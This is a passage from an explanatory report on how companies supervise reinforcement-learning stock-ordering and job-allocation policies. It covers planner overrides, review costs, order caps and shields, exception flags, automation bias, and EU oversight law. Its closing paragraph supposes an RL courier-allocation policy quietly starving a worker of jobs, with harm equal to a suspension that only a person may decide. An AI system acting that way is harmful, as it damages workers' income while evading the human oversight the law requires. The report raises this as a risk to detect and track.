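A company shouldn't adapt to every deviation, though. An ordering policy that ordered more in anticipation of panic buying would repeat the mistake Alibaba's buyers made during the lockdowns.

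### A classroom experiment with language models

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested a different source of advice, with no RL involved. In their preregistered experiment, 69 participants each played three inventory games based on real sales data, with a different form of help in each. The basic advice came from a capped base-stock rule. A language model could also read that advice, the product description and the calendar, then accept or change the advice. The table shows average profit on a common scale.

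| Who decided | Score |
|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.376 |
| Language model, advised by the rule | 0.482 |
| Person, advised by the rule | 0.466 |
| Person, advised by the language model | 0.534 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

People with the language model's advice earned about 11% more than the model alone and about 15% more than people who had only the rule. This is unusual, since a 2024 meta-analysis cited by Baek and colleagues found that people working with AI often do no better than the stronger of the two alone.

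The design of the game partly explains this. Some orders never arrived, and participants reordered when the language model failed to notice. Participants who could only give general guidance every four periods did not improve on the model's own score, perhaps because their guidance came too late for such problems.

The higher average could still be due to sorting. If weak players copy the model and strong players ignore it, the average rises even though nobody outperforms both the model and their own unaided play. Ruling this out would require knowing how each person would have done both with and without the model's advice, but each person played each game only once. Baek and colleagues therefore calculate a lower bound on the share of people who did outperform both.

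The logic of such a bound is short. Write X for a person's score without the model's advice, Y for the same person's score with it, and a for the model's own score. Choose any threshold t that is at least a. Everyone with Y above t and X at or below t has beaten both alternatives. Therefore

share who benefit ≥ P(Y > t) − P(X > t).

Suppose the model scores 0.48 and the threshold t is 0.50. If 70% of people score above 0.50 with the model's advice, compared with 30% without it, the advice must have helped at least 40%, because people who would have passed 0.50 unaided can account for at most 30 of the 70 percentage points. The two percentages can come from different people, as long as they are assigned to the groups at random.

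The estimated bound was between 30% and 60%, depending on the game. The 69 players were split among three forms of help, leaving about 23 per group in each game, so these estimates are fairly rough. Players managed one product at a time and could see the true demand even after selling out, conditions that planners seldom have. Newer language models may detect more of the lost orders, which would leave less for people to correct.

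### Why the results differ

Private information explains a lot of the variation in results. Overrides helped with new car parts and local events, where people knew something the system couldn't, and had little effect or did harm where the system had plenty of relevant data. The evidence on uncertainty is less consistent. Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, found in a retail field experiment that people added the most to forecasts with long horizons and low uncertainty. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses data from a large retailer, reports that overrides helped when there was little historical data or uncertainty was high. The two studies might be measuring different kinds of uncertainty. If demand is random, nobody can predict it better than the system, but if it is uncertain because the product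 is new, a phone call to a supplier may help.

Incentives also matter. The same retailer's managers did worse when colleagues pressured them. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* suggests measures such as selling on consignment, where the supplier owns the goods until they sell and so has less reason to push for large orders.

BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that Amazon warehouse managers overrode software that recommends how many workers each area needs, and found loopholes to add staff hours. Nothing indicates that this software uses RL. A manager whose area has to meet a target has a reason to hold on to staff, but some of the managers' complaints were about real faults, such as moving workers away after a brief dip in packages.

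The evidence on whether large changes help more than small ones is mixed. Baek and colleagues cite a 2009 study of four supply-chain companies in which small changes to forecasts tended to reduce accuracy and large ones tended to improve it. That would make sense if people made large changes only when they had definite news, but the grocery planners' large increases were often wrong. The direction of a change seems to be a more reliable guide than its size, since decreases did better than increases both at the grocery retailer and in the six pooled studies.

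People sometimes reject an algorithm that performs better than they do, particularly after seeing it make a mistake. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and Huelden and colleagues list it as a possible cause of bad price changes. It is difficult to identify from the override rate. In the second spare-parts experiment, merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products and profit rose, while the grocery planners changed 5% of forecasts and accuracy didn't improve.

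Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* studied 181 recruiters who reviewed job applications, some with better AI advice than others. Those with the better AI were less accurate because they put in less effort. Recruitment is far from supply chains, but the result suggests that improving a policy may make its supervisors less careful.

Selection can make any of these effects look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose the orders that planners override cost 50 on average, and the orders they leave alone cost 20. This comparison makes the overrides look harmful even if planners picked difficult orders that would have cost 70 without them. Only an experiment that blocks some overrides at random can show whether they reduce costs. Selection also limits Zalando's first experiment, which included only proposals that ranked poorly and so couldn't show the effect of overrides in general.

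El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* reports that one internal Amazon document argued the company can't properly measure an algorithm's accuracy without controlling whether people follow it, and that another set a goal of much stricter enforcement in 2026. Amazon responded that it is only testing the software at a small number of US sites and that managers still make the final decisions. The measurement problem is real, but enforcing the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts would be enough to show how good the algorithm is and how much the managers' overrides are worth.

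### How one override changes later orders

A planner's change to today's order affects what the ordering policy orders tomorrow, whereas a worker who puts an item in a bigger box doesn't affect the next package. For example, the warehouse from the first section orders up to a target of 32 units, and orders arrive two mornings later. Demand is now 10 units every day except Wednesday, when a street festival raises it to 18. The policy doesn't account for the festival, so on Monday the planner, who knows about it, raises the order from 10 to 18.

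| Day | Demand | On hand, no override | Order | Lost sales | On hand, Monday override | Order | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 10 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 18 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Thursday | 10 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 18 | 6 |
| Friday | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Saturday | 10 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 10 | 0 |

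The override prevents Wednesday's shortage but causes one on Thursday. On Tuesday morning, the policy counts eight more units on the way than usual and cuts its order by eight, because it has no information about the festival visitors who will buy them. It then places a large order on Thursday to catch up, which leaves too much stock on Saturday. Although the planner was right about the festival, the override raises the total cost over the six days from 60 to 68, using the usual costs of 1 for a leftover unit and 9 for a lost sale.

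The planner could fix this by also holding Tuesday's and Wednesday's orders at 10, but it is easier to raise the target to 40 for the first three mornings. The policy then orders 18, 10 and 10 by itself and returns to normal on Thursday, with no lost sales and a total cost of 12.

The example uses a base-stock rule, which cancels the whole override the next day. A learned policy that responds to extra stock within the proven limits would usually cancel only part of it. If the planner adds hundreds of units instead of eight, the override may also push stock to levels that were rare in the policy's training, where its orders are less reliable.

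An override can look like a success if a company checks only one day's results. Randomising single orders in an experiment would mix the effects of overrides together, because an override on Monday changes the order tested on Tuesday. An experiment on an ordering policy therefore has to block or allow all overrides for a product or a store over several lead times, and compare the total costs. The first spare-parts experiment did this by following or ignoring overrides in whole stores for a year.

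### What carries over to RL policies

Apart from Alibaba's trial, none of these studies tested an RL policy, so their findings apply to RL only by inference. The inference is strongest for findings about people. Planners who are too optimistic about promotions, or who give in to pressure from sales staff, will probably behave the same way whatever kind of system they supervise. The sizes of the effects, such as the 5.77% loss and the 4.92% gain, are much less likely to hold at another company with another system.

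Overrides should be less likely to help as policies improve. The formula at the start of this section implies that a planner's changes reduce the spread of errors only if their correlation with the system's errors is below −½ σ_η / σ_ε. For changes with a standard deviation of 10, the threshold is −0.25 when the system's errors have a standard deviation of 20, and −0.5 when they have one of 10. The planner would therefore need to be right much more consistently to improve the more accurate system. The formula is for forecasts, but the same reasoning should apply to orders.

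A policy with many inputs also makes double counting more likely, because a planner may add stock for a promotion that the policy has already accounted for. A conventional system displays a forecast that the planner can check, but an RL policy that goes directly from data to an order has none.

For the same reason, changing the forecast, the most successful kind of override in the spare-parts experiments, isn't possible with every RL policy. It would suit a design like Alibaba's, which uses forecasts to set the target. A planner could raise the near-term forecast for the week of the festival, and the policy would account for the change every morning until the festival was over. Nobody seems to have tested whether planners who correct an RL policy this way do better than planners who change its orders.

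## Which form of supervision suits which decision?

Planners can correct a policy's forecasts or orders only if they have time to review them. Checking 1% of Alibaba's 143,000 to 250,000 daily decisions, at a minute each, would take 24 to 42 hours of work a day, or three to five full-time planners.

Checking a random 1% of decisions would correct very little. Suppose the policy makes 200,000 decisions a day and 200 of them are seriously wrong. A sample of 2,000 would contain about two of those, and the other 198 or so would take effect. The sample is more useful for measuring the error rate. If planners recognise the bad orders they check, after 30 days they would have found about 60 in 60,000 decisions. That puts the error rate at 0.1%, give or take 0.025 percentage points.

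### When a review pays for itself

Write p for the probability that a decision is wrong, d for the chance that a reviewer notices and corrects it, L for the loss this prevents, and c for the cost of the review. The review is worthwhile if

p · d · L > c.

If a planner costs 100 an hour, a one-minute review costs 1.67. With a loss of 500 per bad order and an 80% chance of catching it, a review saves money only if p, the probability that the order is wrong, is above 1.67 / 400, or about 1 in 240. The average order in the example has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, so reviewing it loses money. The formula slightly overstates the value of reviews because it leaves out delays and good orders that planners change for the worse.

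The cost of an error and its reversibility both affect L, since a mistake that the next order can fix does less damage. Information that people have and the system lacks affects d. The number of decisions per day determines whether a company has enough people to review them, even if each review would pay for itself. The table compares four decisions on these four properties.

| Decision | Number per day | Cost of an error | Reversible? | Do people know more? | Supervision |
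|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine replenishment | Up to hundreds of thousands | Usually small | Mostly | Seldom | Goals and limits, plus exceptions |
| New product launch | A few | Moderate | Partly | Often | Approval at first, then as for routine orders |
| Large one-off purchase | Less than one | Very large | No | Often | Approval |
| Rerouting in a disruption | None, then many at once | Varies widely | Only for a short time | Often | Exceptions, with approval for customer commitments |

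For routine replenishment, Cohen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, expect a similar division of labour, with RL automating stable, repetitive orders and planners handling oversight, exceptions and strategic trade-offs. Their position paper, which grew out of a book with 42 contributors, offers informed opinion and does not test this arrangement. Some routine orders are also harder to reverse than others. If a product sells 10 units a day, a surplus of 500 takes 50 days to clear. That delay is a nuisance with batteries, but most of a yoghurt surplus would have to be thrown away, so perishable goods need tighter limits.

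For a new product, p is higher and people often have information the system lacks, which is probably why overrides helped with new products in the first spare-parts experiment. A planner could approve the demand forecast and the first few orders, then let the policy place orders without approval once its forecast errors have fallen to the usual level.

For a large purchase, even an expensive review is easy to justify. If a retailer has one chance to order 20,000 winter coats at 40 each, a day's review by three people costs 2,400, or 0.3% of the purchase. But if the reviewers have no information that the system lacks, their approval adds little. The retailer might do better to make the decision more reversible, for example by ordering 12,000 coats now and paying for an option on 8,000 more.

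Rerouting is the hardest to classify because it covers very different decisions, from sending a van around a closed road, which is cheap and easy to undo, to replacing a delayed flight from Boston to London. Josh Medow, who runs a medical shipping company, told TechTarget that replacing the flight can mean finding another carrier, weighing the customer's options, updating the customs broker and notifying the recipient, and that he doesn't expect to leave such cases to AI soon. In the same article, an executive at SAP, which sells supply chain software, favours human approval where several companies or customer commitments are involved, and no human involvement for many smaller decisions. Both were talking mainly about language-model systems.

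Approval takes time, which is scarce in a disruption. A company can approve many decisions in advance, for example by letting the system switch to any carrier on an approved list if the extra cost is below 500 and the delivery date is still met. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, also recommend setting such thresholds before a disruption. They warn that companies with similar data and logic could all turn to the same suppliers at once. Someone approving a single reroute would be unlikely to notice this.

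Planners aren't always the safer choice in a crisis. A disruption takes the policy outside its training data, but it also puts planners under pressure. During the lockdowns, Alibaba's buyers did worse than the company's RL policy.

### Caps and shields

An order cap is the simplest limit. If the cap is 100 units and the policy proposes 140, the company orders 100. In his model of a blood bank, Gross replaced the policy's medium-large orders with smaller ones, as a cap might, and recalculated the probabilities of running out and of filling the store. Both stayed nearly the same, apparently because the policy placed these orders when it already had plenty of stock. A cap would therefore have done little harm there, but the test doesn't show that it would have prevented anything.

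Capping each order doesn't stop a policy from ordering too much again and again. If a product sells 40 units a week and the policy orders 100 every week, stock grows by 60 a week. Capping the inventory position does stop it, because the largest permitted order is then

max(cap − inventory position, 0).

With a cap of 300 and a position of 280, the policy can order at most 20 units.

Neither cap would catch many small errors in the same direction. If a data fault adds five units to each of 200,000 orders, every order looks normal, but the company buys a million extra units in a day. A limit on total daily spending would catch this, so supervision by goals and limits should include limits on totals.

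A shield is more flexible than a cap because it works out which actions are acceptable in the current situation and blocks the rest. For a blood bank, it might permit only orders that fit in the store and keep the chance of a shortage below 1%. If that allows between 5 and 9 units and the policy proposes 3, the shield could raise the order to 5. Gross notes that penalties in the reward are often not enough for complex safety requirements. A policy can still take a penalized action if it gains enough reward elsewhere, whereas a shield blocks the action.

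The shields Gross describes operate during training, so the policy learns with them in place. Adding a shield afterwards is easier, but its corrections may lead to stock levels that were rare in training. A shield also depends on the accuracy of its demand model, and it needs a fallback, such as referring the case to a planner, for when no order meets every condition. According to Gross, researchers had not yet applied shields to inventory management, so there is no field evidence that they work there.

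### Where to set a flag

One kind of flag for supervision by exception looks for unfamiliar states. The obvious method is to flag an order if any input falls outside the range that covered 99.8% of the training data. With 190 inputs, as in one of Alibaba's tests, this would flag

1 − 0.998¹⁹⁰ ≈ 32%

of perfectly ordinary orders if the inputs were independent. Widening each range until only one value in 100,000 falls outside it would reduce this to about 0.2%, or 380 orders out of 200,000. But it would still miss unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as a normal amount on the shelf with nothing on the way, so those need a check of their own.

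Another kind of flag compares the policy's order with that of a simple rule. Small differences aren't worth reviewing. Cohen and colleagues point out that it hardly matters whether predicted demand is 63.5 or 65.3 units if the product ships in cases of 24. Large differences are harder to interpret, because they come from the policy's best decisions as well as its worst. If the rule uses the same forecast as the policy, a bad forecast will distort both orders without triggering the flag.

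Any flag needs a threshold. The invented figures below continue the example of 200,000 orders a day, of which 200 are bad.

| Flag orders above | Flags per day | Bad orders flagged | Share of flags that are bad | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the rule's order | 200 | 40 | 20% | 3 |
| 3 times | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 17 |
| 2 times | 4,000 | 150 | 3.8% | 67 |
| 1.5 times | 20,000 | 180 | 0.9% | 333 |

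Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 flags 3,000 more orders and catches 50 more bad ones, or 1 in 60. Reviews pay for themselves when at least 1 in 240 flagged orders is bad, so the extra work is worthwhile. Lowering the threshold again to 1.5 flags another 16,000 orders but catches only 30 more bad ones, or 1 in 533, so those reviews aren't worthwhile. The 0.9% average in the last row is well above the break-even rate of about 0.4%, but it is misleading because it includes the 4,000 orders that a threshold of 2 would have flagged anyway.

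This calculation also assumes that planners stay equally alert at both thresholds. If they catch 80% of the flagged bad orders at a threshold of 2, they stop 120. If the extra false alarms at 1.5 mean they catch only 50%, they stop 90 and do five times the work.

A company with three planners can't do 67 hours of reviews a day. It could rank the flags by likely loss and have the planners check the top 1,440, which is all they have time for. A disruption might increase the number of flags tenfold and leave most of them unread, so a sudden increase should itself alert a supervisor. The random sample described at the start of this section is still useful, because planners who check only flagged orders won't find the bad orders that weren't flagged. Without the sample, the company couldn't fill in the table for its own products.

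### Fallback rules and monitoring

If an input is missing or a state is too unfamiliar, the company can use a simple rule instead of the policy to set the order. The rule shouldn't depend on the data that failed. For example, if the forecast is unavailable, the rule can use average sales over the past month.

Someone also has to decide what happens if nobody answers a flag before the supplier's deadline. Placing no order could leave shelves empty because a planner took a day off, while placing the policy's order would make the flag pointless. The simple rule's order is a sensible default for routine products, but waiting is usually safer for a large irreversible purchase.

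Flags concern single orders, but a policy can also get gradually worse at all of them. Cohen and colleagues write that models can degrade silently as the data changes. They think the hardest questions are often who is accountable when this happens and how quickly the company can detect and correct it. Stockouts reveal a fault late, because with a lead time and review period of seven days, it can't affect stock for a week, and by then the policy has placed another million orders. The company can see changes in the inputs, and in the average gap between the policy's orders and the simple rule's, on the same day.

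Overall averages can also hide a local failure. If 1,000 of the million pairs went from a stockout rate of 3% to 50%, the overall rate would rise to only 3.05%. The company could instead monitor 1,000 groups of 1,000 pairs. If each group gave a false alarm once in 1,000 days, someone would investigate about one a day, which is manageable.

The flags need their own review after each retraining. A surplus that was missing from the old version's training data may be in the new version's, so the number of flags can fall even if the orders are no better. Running both versions on the same past days, with the same flagging rules, would show how much of a change in the number of flags comes from the new training data.

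### Why a supervisor may never learn which is better

Planners who approve a policy's decisions before they take effect may never learn how far to trust it, although the expectation that they gradually will is one argument for this form of supervision. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows this mathematically. In its model, a supervisor repeatedly sees a machine's recommendation and decides whether to act, for example by ordering a biopsy. She finds out whether the machine was right only if she acts, which is called verification bias.

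De Véricourt and Gurkan model a rational supervisor who correctly updates her opinion of the machine after each result. But because the stakes are high, she concentrates on getting the current case right. Her opinion influences when she acts, which determines what evidence she sees next. Under some conditions, she hesitates forever and keeps overruling the machine from time to time without ever dismissing it. In some cases, she may also wrongly conclude that the machine is better. ESMT Berlin (2023), where both researchers work, points out that persistent overriding therefore doesn't have to come from distrust of machines.

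The closest equivalent in retail is deciding which products to stock. Suppose a buyer wants to stock ten products, a policy recommends ten others, and the buyer has the final say. If six of the buyer's products sell well, the buyer's choices look respectable. Eight of the policy's might have sold well, but there is no way to know because they were never stocked, and next season's evidence will be just as one-sided.

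Replenishment has a milder version of the problem. Stockouts hide unmet demand, so planners who cut orders learn less about their mistakes than planners who raise orders.

A company can escape this learning failure by following the policy in a few randomly chosen disagreements, for example by stocking three of the ten products the buyer rejected. This costs money if the buyer was right. The model shows that the failure can happen but doesn't show how common it is among planners.

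### Advice for people who don't always follow it

Approval creates another problem if the policy assumes that people will accept all its orders. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model a person who follows a recommendation with probability θ and otherwise does what they have always done:

actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × old habit.

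In an invented example, a shop sells 10 units a day and can receive deliveries on Monday and Friday mornings. The buyer usually orders 70 units on Monday. The policy recommends 40 on Monday and 30 on Friday to reduce leftover stock. If each unit left over at night costs 1 and each lost sale costs 9, the buyer's usual order costs 210 a week and the policy's plan costs 90. But if the buyer accepts the smaller Monday order and then, out of habit, orders nothing on Friday, the shop loses 30 sales and the week costs 330.

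If the buyer decides independently each time, the expected cost is

(1 − θ) · 210 + θ · [θ · 90 + (1 − θ) · 330].

| Share of recommendations followed | Expected weekly cost |
|---|---|
| 0% | 210 |
| 25% | 225 |
| 50% | 210 |
| 80% | 152 |
| 100% | 90 |

A buyer who follows a quarter of the advice does worse than one who ignores all of it. Adherence can be about that low in practice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note that merchants in the first spare-parts experiment overrode about 71% of the recommendations, though those recommendations were about which products to drop.

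The policy can allow for this by changing its advice. In the example, recommending 40 units on Monday is best if the buyer follows more than about 56% of recommendations. Between about 43% and 56%, the best advice is 50 or 60 units, and below that it is the old order of 70. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the best advice always changes in steps like these, and that adjusted advice never does worse than the old habit. Unadjusted advice can do worse by any amount, depending on the problem.

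In a simulation of a machine that needs occasional repairs, unadjusted advice earned up to 13.34% less than adjusted advice when the operator's habit was never to repair the machine. The gap disappeared once the operator followed at least 88% of recommendations. When the habit was to repair the machine only after it broke, the largest loss was 4.01%. These results come from theory and simulation, without any data on real planners.

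Because each order affects later ones, a company that uses approval should measure how often its planners accept recommended orders and include that rate in its simulator. This adjustment is unnecessary when one decision doesn't affect the next. The company could also let planners take over a product for a whole ordering cycle instead of changing single orders, since the damage in the example comes from mixing two plans that each work on their own.

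The model assumes that a person who rejects the advice falls back on habit. This assumption is pessimistic, because a planner who has just heard that a factory is closing will often do better than habit. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also show that if neither the advice nor the habit is the best possible, a mixture of the two can beat both.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

People can also follow advice too readily, which is known as automation bias. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, for example, put in less effort when their AI was better. Cohen and colleagues describe another cause. In experiments from 2024, managers were more likely to blame people for rejecting an AI's advice, even when rejecting it was correct. A planner whose managers do this has good reason to approve an order that looks wrong. The experiments fit Hosseini Dolatabad's opinion, in *Why Supply Chains Still Need Humans in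 the AI Era*, that decisions may gradually shift to algorithms this way without anyone having decided that they should.

Neither finding comes from planners who supervise an RL policy. A company can measure the problem in its own team by regularly adding a few deliberately bad orders to the approval queue, though these must never reach a supplier. If planners accept 10 out of 20, d in the earlier formula is 50%, and many reviews that seemed worthwhile no longer are.

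There is less evidence on loss of skill. Cohen and colleagues warn that, without structured training, workers' gains from AI guidance may level off, leaving them dependent on it instead of more expert. They also cite evidence that experienced workers can gain as much from AI as beginners, or more. Measurements of planners' skill before and after automation seem to be lacking.

Automating orders may also reduce the supply of future planners. In a Gartner survey of 509 supply chain leaders, described in MHL News' *Agentic AI to Replace Entry Level Supply Chain Hiring* (2026), 55% expected AI agents to reduce the need for entry-level hiring, and 86% said companies would need new ways to develop talent. The survey measured expectations, not observed changes. But if planners learn to judge unusual orders by placing thousands of ordinary ones, a company that automates the ordinary ones will have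 to train planners differently. It could have new planners decide some orders before seeing the policy's decision. This would also show whether the company still has people who could take over if the policy failed.

### What companies say they want

In Capgemini's 2026 survey of 1,000 senior executives in 13 countries, 84% said people must keep the authority to validate AI-generated decisions (MHL News). Only 25% expected fully automated supply chains within three to five years, down from 37% in 2025. The 2025 survey also had 1,000 respondents, all at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion (Capgemini Research Institute, 2025). The drop is too large to be sampling error alone, though a different mix of respondents could explain part of it.

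Other surveys had similar results. In one by RELEX, which sells planning software, 54% of respondents preferred AI to recommend decisions and people to approve them, and 10% trusted fully autonomous decisions (tedarikzinciri-news, 2026). Express Computer's *Genpact and HFS Research* reports that nearly 80% of organisations across 11 industries run their AI agents under supervision, with people approving most actions. Supply chain chiefs told McDaniel (2026), a Gartner analyst, that very little of their work is autonomous so far.

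These answers are poor evidence about RL ordering policies because the Capgemini and Genpact surveys mainly concern AI agents, which commonly use a language model to plan steps and operate other software. Georgia Tech's *The Age of Autonomous Supply Chains is Here* describes research in which language models with guardrails outperformed human teams in tests. But a language model can respond differently to the same input, and an agent that can email suppliers or change contracts can fail in far more ways than an ordering policy. An ordering policy only chooses a quantity, so a company can cap its orders and test it on years of past demand.

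The surveys also didn't measure whether the preferred arrangement works better. Approving every order at Alibaba's scale would take the 300 to 500 planners calculated in the first section, so a preference for approval can't be met for every decision there. The 84% who want people to keep authority over AI decisions could have that under any of the three forms of supervision, including the one in which planners set the limits and rarely review individual orders.

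## What human oversight does the law require?

European Union law requires human oversight mainly for decisions about people, such as which courier gets a delivery job or who works on Saturday. For most stock orders, a company can choose its own form of supervision. The relevant rules are in the AI Act, the Platform Work Directive (which covers delivery apps and similar businesses) and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

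| | AI Act, high-risk rules | Platform Work Directive | GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions? | Uses on a fixed list, such as allocating tasks by behaviour | Those that significantly affect people working through a platform | Those with legal or similarly significant effects on a person |
| Does the system have to be AI? | Yes | No | No |
| Does human approval take a decision outside the rules? | Not by itself | No | Yes, if the review is genuine |
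| Starting date | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | May 2018 |

The AI Act doesn't treat RL differently from other machine learning. It covers only AI systems, and its recitals exclude software that just carries out rules written by people. A warehouse that allocates shifts by a hand-written formula might therefore avoid the Act, but it would be covered if it used an RL policy with the same inputs. The other two laws would apply in either case.

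### Why stock ordering is usually outside the AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. These are either part of a regulated product, such as a lift, or have a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, and a system falls under it based only on its intended purpose. Ordering stock is not on the list. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* notes that the guidelines are not binding, though regulators will probably use them as a benchmark.

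Two entries on the list come close to logistics. One covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but not food retail. To fall under this entry, a system must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, and the company must be one that its government has identified as critical. The European Commission excludes systems that only optimise cost or efficiency.

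A reinforcement-learning policy that orders replacement valves for a water company is probably not high-risk, even though a missing valve could delay a repair. A system that detects when a valve is so worn that it endangers people could be high-risk. If the company combined the two, the whole system might become high-risk, because the Commission treats linked components as one system when they serve a high-risk purpose together.

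The other entry covers employment, including systems that monitor or evaluate workers, decide on promotion or dismissal, or allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". The Commission counts punctuality, customer ratings and the share of offered jobs a worker accepts as behaviour or traits, but not availability, a forklift permit or distance from a delivery address.

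The legal status of an RL policy can therefore depend on its inputs. Removing workers' speed scores may not be enough, because a policy that receives each worker's identity could learn from experience who is slow. The draft guidelines also cover allocation based on inferred productivity.

### What Article 14 asks for

The current text of the AI Act's oversight rule, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The rule's purpose is to limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That doesn't include protecting profit, which was the aim of most overrides in the retail experiments.

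The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse a decision
- stop the system safely

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, so supervision by exception could be enough for some systems. The article normally requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for certain biometric identification systems. It also doesn't require evidence that overrides improve decisions. A company could give a supervisor all five abilities and still get poor results if the supervisor has no useful information.

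The provider, which develops the system or has it developed, must build in oversight measures or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to put in place. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that deployers must assign competent people to oversight and tell those affected about the AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *EU AI Act Explainer Pt 4 AI at Work* (2025) notes that an employer who builds its own system can be both provider and deployer. A retailer that trained its own scheduling policy would therefore also need technical documentation, a risk assessment and an entry in the EU database. These are much easier to prepare during development than afterwards.

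A manager's approval doesn't take a system off the high-risk list. The European Commission reasons that human involvement can't change a system's purpose. Systems for minor tasks, such as compiling attendance records into a report, can be exempt, and the human role can help show that a task is minor. But systems that profile people don't qualify for the exemption.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

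The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and a year later for AI in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The 2027 date would apply to a warehouse scheduler, and the 2028 date to a safety component in the warehouse's lift.

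One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards showing companies how to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates don't depend on the remaining standards.

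A system already in use before the relevant date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This could matter a great deal for RL because companies retrain their policies often. Regulators might treat retraining on newer data with the same inputs and reward as maintenance, and adding workers' acceptance rates to the inputs as a significant design change, but this is only a guess. A company that wants to rely on this rule should at least keep a record of what each retraining changed.

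### Delivery platforms

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, applies to businesses that organise paid work by individuals at customers' request and use automated systems to monitor those workers or make decisions about them. Its rules on automated decisions protect self-employed couriers as well as employees. The rules cover decisions that a system takes or supports, so a platform can't avoid them by having a dispatcher approve each one.

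Article 10 requires the platform to evaluate, at least every two years, how individual automated decisions affect workers, with the involvement of their representatives. The platform must have enough staff for this, with the training and authority to override the system. The article protects these staff from dismissal or discipline for doing their job, which is valuable because managers tend to blame people who reject an AI's advice. Only a human may suspend or close a courier's account, or make a decision that does equivalent harm.

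Article 11 gives couriers a right to an explanation of any decision the system takes or supports, and access to a contact person who can discuss it. For serious decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Couriers can also request a review, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that isn't possible, pay compensation. Article 11 doesn't apply to people who count as business users under the EU's 2019 regulation on online platforms.

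Because reviews happen on request, the workload can be manageable. A platform with 5,000 couriers who each do 20 jobs a day makes 100,000 allocations a day. If couriers questioned one in 5,000 allocations, staff would have 20 cases a day to review.

The information duties may be harder to meet with an RL policy. Under Article 9, the platform must tell couriers the main parameters the system uses and their relative importance. A neural network doesn't supply this by itself, and an inaccurate estimate would mislead couriers about how the system makes decisions. The platform must also announce changes that affect working conditions or the organisation of work before it introduces them. A retrained policy that gives more weight to acceptance rates would seem to require such a notice, even if the code hadn't changed.

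Member states have to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. If a country is late, a courier there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform, but can still rely on the GDPR. Breaches of the directive's data protection rules, including Articles 9 to 11, can lead to fines up to the GDPR maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

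### When GDPR Article 22 applies

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Ranking a courier so low that their income falls by a third probably meets that test, but refusing them one job worth a few euros probably doesn't.

"Solely" is hard to apply because a person's approval can be a formality, as the EDPS warned. A manager who approves 200 workers' shifts in ten minutes spends about three seconds on each worker, which is probably too little to count as a review.

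Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly consented to. Consent is a weak basis at work, since employees can rarely refuse freely. A platform that has to assign a job within seconds has a better argument for necessity than a warehouse that plans next week's shifts. If a company relies on the contract or consent, the worker can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

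### Three systems compared

A policy that orders shampoo makes no decision about a person, so none of these rules requires anyone to be able to override it or receive an explanation of its orders. But if the company used an AI tool to score its planners on how often they make bad overrides, that tool could be high-risk because it would evaluate employees' performance, even though the ordering policy is not high-risk.

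For a policy that assigns jobs to couriers, the oversight required depends partly on its inputs. The European Commission says systems that assign work by distance should generally not be high-risk. If the policy also uses acceptance rates or response times, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2027. The Platform Work Directive applies either way, and trained staff must be able to override an allocation. They should be able to see the inputs the policy used, how much each one mattered, and the courier's account of what happened.

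An RL policy could also learn to send a courier almost no work without ever suspending the account. Withholding any one job would be trivial, but together these decisions might do as much harm as a suspension, which only a person may impose. It is uncertain how the courts will treat such a case. A cautious platform would track each courier's share of jobs and have a person investigate any sharp fall.

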